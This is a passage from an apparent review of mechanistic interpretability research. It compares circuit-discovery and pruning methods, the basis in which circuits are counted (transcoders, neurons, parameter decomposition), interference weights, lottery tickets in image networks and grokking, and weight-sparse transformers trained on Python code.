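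Suppose a main head normally adds 4 to the score of the right name and its backup adds nothing, but the backup adds 3 when the main head is missing. If adding 2 is enough for the model to choose that name, a mask can keep either head and remove the other. The circuit with the backup is then sufficient, even though the backup contributes nothing in the intact network. In the A OR B network, by contrast, both nodes are on whenever the input is on.

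Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups of this kind, because all of them are active when the model runs normally. Their accuracy tests do not establish this, because they run each circuit with everything else ablated, and ablation activates backups.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched directly for a backup in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. Their models had to predict whether a living agent or an inanimate cause should come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". They ranked the edges of four language models with a version of edge attribution patching and found circuits that restored at least 85% of the difference between such prompts. These circuits contained 2% to 13% of the edges.

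They then removed each circuit and searched the rest of the model. No new circuit restored even 0.1% of the difference. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best replacement restored between 1.6% and 5.6% of it. Repeating the original search with different examples gave nearly the same circuits, with overlaps of at least 80%.

This is evidence against a compact backup, but one of the highest-ranked connections ran from the input to the first MLP. Cutting it could damage much of what a model does, so a backup that also relied on the first MLP would fail along with the main circuit. Punzo and colleagues add that the backup could be spread over many more connections, or appear only with a different search objective, and they do not regard their circuits as unique.

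The high overlap between their runs is also weaker evidence of uniqueness than it seems. Attribution patching gives each edge one score and keeps the highest-scoring edges, so similar data should produce similar circuits even if other circuits would also work. Unlike the search by Chen and colleagues, this method was not designed to find alternatives.

### Different edges, one computation

Two circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. This happened in the Boolean networks when codes for a clause moved from one hidden unit to another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this idea with a copying task. After a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model has to produce D. The rule doesn't depend on the words, so they varied only how common the words were. They ran ACDC on five Pythia language models, three times per model for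 each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 80% | 76% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160 million | 59% | 56% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410 million | 45% | 43% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1 billion | 48% | 47% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
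| 1.4 billion | 39% | 37% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

For the last two columns, Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that had appeared in only one. The edges found only with rare words helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones, which suggests that they did little specific to rare words. The same number of random edges added less than three points. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges turned up in all three runs. ACDC seems to have chosen almost arbitrarily between edges that could serve the same purpose.

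If different subnetworks can suffice for one behaviour, keeping only the edges that every circuit shares can discard something the computation needs. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Keeping the edges common to at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model except the smallest.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the model's internal state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whichever bands were involved. But the copying worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so this result reveals little about how the model computed the answer.

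To check whether the tests could detect two mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that, in six of these models, copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, although it might miss a subtle one inside a component.

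The Pythia circuits overlapped far more than the 4.1% that Chen and colleagues reported, because no penalty discouraged overlap. "One mechanism" describes well what an ordinary search finds on the copying task. That description may not apply to circuits that a search has forced to be different, because they may work in ways the model does not, as the three-edge circuit probably does.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches return different circuits. The search may be noisy, several small circuits may be sufficient, or the model may really have several routes that each produce the behaviour. They note that only targeted ablation of several circuits could establish the third. The one comparable result from GPT-2 is evidence against it, since removing one of Chen and colleagues' two circuits broke the behaviour.

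### Circuits that stay the same when the data change

Another response is to keep only the parts that a search selects reliably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this for any search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Run the search on what is left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions.
4. Keep the parts selected in nearly every run, for instance more than 95%, and rule out those that are almost never selected.
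5. Abstain on the rest, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

If p is the deletion probability and τ the required share of runs, the decisions on all the parts kept or ruled out are guaranteed to stay the same under up to r changes to the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

A change means adding, removing or replacing one example. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the number of runs is finite. With larger datasets and more deletion, Anani and colleagues obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes.

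The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, they reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges instead of 30%. In an ImageNet classifier, circuits for single classes reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the units, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70%. The full classifier scored 78%.

Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that certification removes misleading parts, such as units that respond to hands in a circuit for digital watches. However, they tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "digital watch" would have scored 100%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits were not reproducing the network's behaviour.

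A stable circuit may also not be the only one. In the A OR B network, a search that always tests A first will remove A and keep B however the data change, so the procedure would certify B as part of the circuit and A as irrelevant. If the search instead removed one of the two at random, each would appear in about half the runs, and the procedure would abstain on both, leaving the certified circuit without either of the nodes that produce the output.

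### One circuit or a family of circuits

Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. If the goal is only to predict or control a model's behaviour, any circuit that allows this may be enough. They compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

The comparison helps less with identifying features. Two circuits from one network can make different predictions, as {A} and {B} did for interventions on the A OR B network.

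It may therefore be better to study all the sufficient circuits together. The parts that nearly all of them share are good candidates for something the behaviour depends on, and parts that can replace each other may have the same role. But which circuits count as sufficient depends on the test. If a circuit only has to choose the right one of two names, the circuits that pass include one that probably just counts the names. Requiring circuits to match the full output distribution excludes many of them, and requiring them to respond to interventions as the full network does should exclude more.

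Méloux and colleagues point out that choosing the smallest explanation is not a good alternative, because a completely different one might need only one more node. They look instead to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a more detailed one. Under this theory, an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In the A OR B network, the explanation that meets these requirements is again {A, B}, which is not minimal.

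## How the answer depends on the units that are counted

Which subnetwork is smallest depends on the unit counted. Lottery-ticket pruning counts weights, and circuit discovery counts nodes or edges. These units come from how engineers specified the network, and its computation may divide into different units.

### Four weights that form one component

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Its weights are

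(0.48, 0.36)
(0.64, 0.48)

where each row belongs to one output. All four weights are nonzero, and each is the product of a number from (0.6, 0.8) and a number from (0.8, 0.6). The layer therefore measures how far its input points along (0.8, 0.6) and writes that amount along (0.6, 0.8). It ignores any input perpendicular to the direction it reads. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, and we can think of it as a single component.

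| Weights removed | Output for the input (0.8, 0.6) | Output for the perpendicular input (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| 0.36 | (0.38, 0.8) | (0.29, 0) |
| Right-hand column | (0.38, 0.51) | (0.29, 0.38) |
| Bottom row | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0) |

Magnitude pruning would first remove the smallest weight, 0.36. The layer would then respond to an input that used to produce no output, and it would write in the wrong direction for the input it used to read. It would have three nonzero weights instead of four, but it would take two components to describe instead of one, as does any two-by-two matrix with exactly three nonzero weights. Removing a column changes the direction the layer reads, and removing a row changes the direction it writes, so no proper subset of the four weights is the original component.

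If we align the input and output coordinates with these two directions, the same layer has just one nonzero weight. In real networks, we can change coordinates this way only in some places. The nonlinear step acts on each hidden unit separately, so mixing the hidden units would change what the network computes. The residual stream of a transformer is only a running total, so its coordinates are much more arbitrary.

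### Winning tickets in other coordinates

Alabdulmohsin, Markeeva and colleagues (2021), in *A Generalized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, extended lottery tickets to any choice of coordinates. They write the d weights of a network as a vector

w = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d

where the v's are perpendicular directions of length 1, which they call a dictionary. In the usual dictionary, each direction changes a single weight. In other dictionaries, a direction can change many weights at once. They then apply iterative magnitude pruning to the a's instead of the weights. They conjecture that every dictionary has a small subset that can match the full network's accuracy after retraining.

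One test used a random dictionary, in which every direction changes all 28,950 weights of a small image classifier. Pruning still found a sparse solution about as accurate as the full network. Another test pruned the first layer of a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with about 52% accuracy. Pruning could remove about 95% of the layer without losing accuracy when the units were the 3,072 numbers that describe an image, and about 98% when they were wave patterns across the whole image. The ticket left by pruning wave patterns was therefore less than half the size of the other.

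Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call these results preliminary and point out that sparsity in a random dictionary has no useful meaning. If even random coordinates contain tickets, finding a ticket is not evidence that its coordinates match the way the network computes.

The conjecture also has a degenerate case, in which a whole network counts as a single unit. The weights of the two-by-two layer form a vector of length 1, (0.48, 0.36, 0.64, 0.48), which could be one of the directions in a dictionary. We could also rescale the weights of any trained network to length 1 and use them as a single direction.

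### Learned features as nodes

Another option is to build circuits from learned features, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that these latents usually combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, so tracing how one latent affects another tends to produce unmanageably large circuits. The paper instead uses a transcoder, a wide network whose units serve as the features. It learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input while activating only a few of those units.

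A 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a "replacement model", built with a cross-layer transcoder, as a proxy for the original model. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer but can write to every later one. This shortens circuits, because a property that persists through ten layers needs only one feature.

A circuit found this way belongs to the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), which also appeared as a LessWrong post, demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes

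(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. Four units in the first layer each detect one way that a pair can differ. One of them is max(0, a − b − 1), which is 1 when a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds the four units and subtracts 1, so its result is positive only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's activations perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features ever turned on. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four detected the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the others detected inputs where one of the pairs matched. The transcoder's circuit therefore has one step where the network has two, even though the network breaks without its second-layer unit. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, recovered both steps.

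The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because activating a new feature in a later layer adds more to the penalty than letting an active feature write to that layer as well. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of a single vector containing all of a feature's output weights. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers then adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, while four separate features would add 4. A circuit made of these units can therefore have a lower penalty because it leaves out steps that the network takes.

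The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. Gemma 2 2B completes a memorised software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer circuit for this completion included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Weakening these features changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer circuit had no equivalent features and looked like pure memorisation.

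The two Gemma transcoders came from different sources, so other differences in training may have contributed. The researchers also acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be correct and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. Per-layer transcoders are not always faithful either. Another article in Transformer Circuits Thread uses the absolute value function to show that such a transcoder can match a layer's outputs through a different mechanism from the layer's own.

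### Neurons as nodes

Researchers turned to learned features partly because they expected circuits of neurons to be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons counted the wrong units. An MLP computes an activation for each neuron and then mixes these activations into an output vector. Earlier work counted the entries of that vector, while Arora and colleagues count the neurons. The nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training, and nothing similar encourages them to align with entries of the output.

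One study compared circuits made of different units on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". The study ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the highest and mean-ablated the rest. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents. A different method of estimating effects closed the remaining gap. With that method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it.

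Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, and using neurons avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But if similarly small sets of neurons and latents both suffice, we cannot use circuit size to determine which of them are the features. The comparison also depended on the search method, since the researchers' first way of estimating effects had favoured the latents.

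In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, when the "Texas" neurons were suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

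These interventions show that some neurons have a causal role that fits their description. But the match is loose, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The other 234 neurons are not in the six groups. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

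### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for components like the one in the two-by-two layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights as one long vector and learns a set of component vectors that add up to it. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should involve few layers and few directions. For each input, APD estimates every component's effect, runs the network with only the most important components, and adjusts them to reproduce the original output.

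The right components depend on the inputs as well as the weights. Suppose a layer has the weights

(0.96, −0.28)
(0.28, 0.96)

This matrix is the sum of the earlier component and a second one, which reads (0.6, −0.8) and writes (0.8, −0.6). If every input lies along one of the two directions they read, each input needs only one component. We can also split the matrix into its two columns. If only one of the layer's two inputs is on at a time, each case needs only one column, but would need both components of the first split. So the smallest description depends on which inputs occur, even though the weights are the same. Magnitude pruning would remove 0.28 and −0.28, which damages the components of either split.

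Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose components they knew in advance. One network represented five features in a plane, as the three-spoked wheel represents three. APD found a component for each feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 10% too short. Standard matrix factorisation could have found only two components, because a plane has two dimensions. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also handled part of a second function.

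APD took too much compute to run on larger networks because each component was as big as the network. It also needed a good guess at how many components to keep, and relied on gradient estimates that are often inaccurate. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with rank-one pieces of individual matrices. Their method estimates each piece's importance with the random masks described earlier. It recovered the known components in all of APD's toy networks, and in harder ones where APD struggled. The pieces still need grouping when a component spans several matrices. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a further variant that reconstructs the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

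*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues discussed earlier, added adversarial ablation and applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights. Of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use, an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The researchers also measured how well the model worked with different sets of pieces:

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
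|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces the method marks as important are only roughly sufficient, because dropping all the others leaves the model about as good as it was 12% of the way through training.

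Bushnaq and colleagues compared this decomposition with transcoders by counting active units per module, active units per MLP layer, and active weights. On all three measures, the decomposition had a lower loss at the same count. This consistent advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives, so it was partly due to the difference in training objectives.

As the number of pieces available to the method increased eightfold, the number it used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used roughly as many features as they had available. This more strongly suggests that the number of pieces used reflects something about the model, although that number also depends on the rank-one restriction and the penalties.

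The pieces also don't match the units that circuit searches usually count, because most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. For example, one pair of pieces in the second layer directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, and ablating one of them greatly reduces that attention. A circuit of attention heads would represent this single interaction between two pieces as several nodes.

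### Interference weights

Even with perfect features, the connections between them would not all be meaningful. If the next layer reads the features of the three-spoked wheel along their own directions, it also picks up the interference described earlier:

| Feature | First reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

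These nine numbers are virtual weights, which describe connections between features and are products of the weights the network stores. The three 1s are the intended connections, and the six −0.5s are interference. Pruning the stored weights cannot remove all the interference and keep the three 1s, because two dimensions cannot carry three completely separate channels.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They define an interference weight as a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

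In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh this connection, so it has little effect, but any effect it has makes the predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues measure a virtual weight's "effectiveness" by how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, and its "helpfulness" by how much removing it would increase the loss. A weight's size was a poor guide to its helpfulness. Some large weights were useful, such as those connecting a feature for Chinese text to Chinese characters, while others were misleading. For example, the strongest positive inputs to a feature for line breaks came from the token's position, but a second path almost cancelled them, leaving a roughly constant signal.

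Magnitude pruning removes small stored weights to get a smaller network that still works. Removing interference means deleting connections that serve no useful function, however large they are, so that the remaining ones show what the model has learned. These connections are virtual weights, and deleting one does not correspond to deleting any stored weight, because each stored weight contributes to many virtual ones. The deleted connections are also a real part of how the original network runs, so a description without them is a cleaned-up version of its computation.

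Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by size did much worse. The remaining 15% still came to about 50 million virtual weights, far more than the number of weights in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average, so a better measure of importance would probably not make the description much sparser. Turner and colleagues suspect the features are the problem, since a model can be "dense in one basis but sparse in another". For example, many connections between individual words might reduce to a few between parts of speech.

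### Whether the match is built into the definition

We could guarantee that a minimal set consists of features by defining features as the units we count. If features are defined as autoencoder latents, for example, any circuit of latents consists of features, whatever the latents represent. Braun and colleagues take a similar step in parameter decomposition. They propose calling components the network's mechanisms if they add up to its weights, are simple, and are few in number for each input.

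Bushnaq and colleagues show how such a definition can fail. For every training example, we could invent a simple component that makes the network give the right output for only that example. We could then add one more component to make them all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one component, and every output would be correct, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that we could write without examining the network. Their ablation tests rule this out, because restoring the components for other examples would change the output.

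A better test is whether a decomposition finds structure that its definition did not guarantee, such as the known components in the toy networks. The stable number of pieces in the language model may be another example, but those pieces do not match features one to one. When the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", four pieces in a row carry the information that "princess" is female, and one of them also responds to women's names and, apparently, to scientific text.

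The number of important pieces also depends on how much accuracy we are willing to lose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could rank pieces on a continuous scale, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one. Each level of accuracy would then have a different minimal set.

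## Where sparse subnetworks do line up with known structure

To check whether a subnetwork matches real structure, researchers need evidence of that structure from outside the search that found the subnetwork. In the best cases so far, this evidence comes from the statistics of photographs, an algorithm researchers had already worked out, or predictions about inputs the search never used.

### Local patches in pruned image networks

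In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit reads only a small patch of the image. Engineers chose this design because nearby pixels tend to be related, and many neurons in the visual cortex also respond to small patches. In a fully connected network, every first-layer unit reads every pixel, and the design doesn't indicate which pixels are neighbours.

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, applied lottery-ticket pruning to a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The network classified ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, into 1,000 classes. Each round removed 30% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their values at training step 1,000. Accuracy rose from less than 9% before pruning to more than 12% with 1% of the weights left. Both figures are low but above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

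At that point the first-layer units had an average of 31 of their 3,072 inputs left. A few units kept far more, whereas random pruning would leave most units close to the average. Removing those few units reduced accuracy the most. Their remaining inputs lay close together in the image, often in lines or small patches, with positive weights beside negative ones. Convolutional networks learn similar detectors for edges and patches of colour.

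This locality depended on what the network had learned. As Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training data to as little as 2% of the original, the benefit of pruning disappeared and the masks came to look random. They also merged the 1,000 classes into ten groups in two ways, using the same photographs. With meaningful groups, such as dogs and devices, the network reached 36% accuracy and pruning produced local masks. With arbitrary groups, it reached at most 13% and the masks were not local.

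Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, looked for the property of photographs that leads pruning to produce local masks. They made artificial images with the same average and pairwise pixel correlations as photographs, but without sharp edges, which involve relationships among three or more pixels. Ten rounds of pruning on these images produced no local masks. The artificial images may also have been harder to classify, which could account for part of the difference.

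They then measured the kurtosis of each hidden unit's total input t, which shows how often the unit responds with unusual strength:

kurtosis = average of (t − mean)⁴ / (variance)²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A value that is 0 for 90% of images and split equally between 1 and −1 for the rest has a kurtosis of 10. An edge detector's output is somewhat like this, because most images have no edge in the right place. Redman and colleagues found that kurtosis rose from round to round with iterative pruning. It rose less when they removed the same number of weights at once, and it did not rise with random pruning.

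The order in which weights were removed also fitted this pattern. For example, removing the weights pruned in round eight would have lowered kurtosis at any earlier stage, and raised it only after round seven. Redman and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which each round of pruning makes the units respond more selectively, and the next round of training builds on that. They did not prune by kurtosis directly, which would have tested whether kurtosis causes the locality.

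The local patches match the structure of photographs, but they come only partly from the dense network's features. A mask made by pruning the dense network in one step was more local than a random mask, so the dense network already had some of this structure. That mask was noisier than the one made by iterative pruning, so repeated pruning and retraining developed the structure further.

### Tickets that shorten delayed generalisation

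Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 112, any sum of 113 or more wraps around. Small networks trained on some of the possible sums first memorise them, and get the remaining sums right only after much more training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer solves this task. It places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network combines the angles with identities such as

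cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

It then scores each possible answer c by summing cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over several frequencies. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough in practice. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1, but an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112 and a full turn is 113. If the five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores only 1.4, while the correct one scores 5.

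Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. So this small sufficient set does consist of features the network uses. But Nanda and colleagues found it by removing frequencies, not weights, and they looked for frequencies because the network's activations were periodic.

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) studied lottery tickets on this task. They trained a small fully connected network on addition with 67 numbers and, at different times during training, made masks that removed the smallest 60% of the weights. They then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained. When they made the mask after the dense network had generalised, at about 25,000 epochs (passes through the data), accuracy on new sums rose almost as soon as accuracy on the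 training sums. With earlier masks, the retrained networks never fully generalised.

The speed-up depended on which weights the mask kept, not on sparsity or smaller starting weights alone. Dense networks still generalised late when their starting weights were scaled down to the ticket's overall size. So did equally sparse networks with random masks or masks from three methods that prune before training.

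The size of the weights still affects how quickly a network generalises. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues held a network's total weight size constant throughout training. The network generalised at every size in the main range they tested, but the delay before it did so grew exponentially with size, roughly doubling when the size was 10% higher. Minegishi and colleagues matched only the starting sizes, so their mask could work partly by changing how the weights shrink during training.

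After 2,000 epochs, the ticket's weights were already periodic across the input numbers. The dense network's weights still looked random at that stage but were clearly periodic by 30,000 epochs. Periodic weights are a sign of the known algorithm, so this is good evidence that the ticket learns the same kind of solution. It is weaker evidence that the ticket keeps the dense network's features, because two periodic networks can use different frequencies. Comparing their frequencies, and removing them as Nanda and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

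Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had only memorised its training sums, froze its weights and learned a mask over them. Within 2,000 epochs, the mask alone raised accuracy on new sums to 92%. One explanation is that the general solution was already forming and the mask removed the memorised answers that interfered with it. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the general mechanism develops before accuracy rises and that training later removes the memorised part. But masks over random weights can also create solutions, so the experiment needs a control that runs the same search on an untrained network.

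Researchers can easily miss a match by looking in the wrong coordinates. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly algorithm. A later paper, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), reports that the solution is sparse when the numbers are reordered as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Since multiplying the numbers only requires adding their exponents, the network can use the same circular method as before.

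### Training a transformer with few weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code with a limit on the number of nonzero weights, instead of pruning a finished network. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The limit began at the full number of weights and tightened over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if later updates made it large enough.

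They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model chooses the right quotation mark to close a string. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the correct answer a probability of 86%. A node was one neuron or one channel in an attention layer or the residual stream, and an edge was one nonzero weight between two nodes.

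At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Part of this difference is automatic, because a sparse model has few weights between any group of nodes. Pruning vision transformers after training also left circuits with far fewer weights, but no fewer nodes. Size is also unreliable evidence because some of Drori's small circuits misrepresented the models they came from. Better evidence comes from three circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand for about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are probably not typical.

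### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP activates whether the mark is single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. A positive value there makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one. The head's query, which partly determines where it reads, seemed to be the same for every token. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant and measured the loss on ordinary code. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

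They also checked whether the circuit's nodes kept their meanings outside the task. On the full training data, one node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node as an especially clear example, and some other nodes in the circuits had more than one meaning.

The two neurons and two attention channels that perform most of the circuit's computation have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, a researcher might be able to find the circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first. That would avoid the main risk of a mask search, which is building whatever subnetwork scores well on the task.

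### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

The second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as [1, 2] needs one, and the last row of a nested list needs two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head applies a threshold to the average, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average exceeds it.

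An average is an unreliable way to count, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the model writes two brackets when the average is above 0.075:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
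| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of mistake, and the full model made both. On long lists, its mistakes closely followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

The circuit's prediction of the full model's mistakes is much stronger evidence than its size. The mask search rewarded correct answers on short examples, so nothing in it favoured a circuit that could predict those mistakes on other text. The stray bracket is a more specific test than long lists, where failure could have many causes. The evidence is weaker for the dense models, because they could make the same mistake through a different mechanism.

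The bracket circuit is simpler than the full computation, in which a later attention layer repeats the count and strengthens it. Gao and colleagues removed this layer and scaled up the first count to compensate. To check that the two counts were redundant, they replaced the second count in the full model with a scaled copy of the first. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the second count. The bracket circuit therefore identifies a feature the model uses, but leaves out some of the parts that carry it.

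The necessity test described earlier is more general evidence that the full model relies on these circuits. Removing a circuit severely damaged the model's performance, and removing larger circuits did slightly more damage. If the model had a complete backup elsewhere, its performance should have survived.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. Much later in the program, a second head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly disentangled.

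### The cost of sparse training and the route back to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered among zeros and do not form such blocks. On the H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues therefore think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

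Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved its ability and its circuits. But the approach has not yet worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed scaling it further as an open problem in November 2026. In more complex tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other work. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, so the circuit would be hard to trace without a chosen task.

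To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. A bridge comes before every attention layer and every MLP. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's outputs when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

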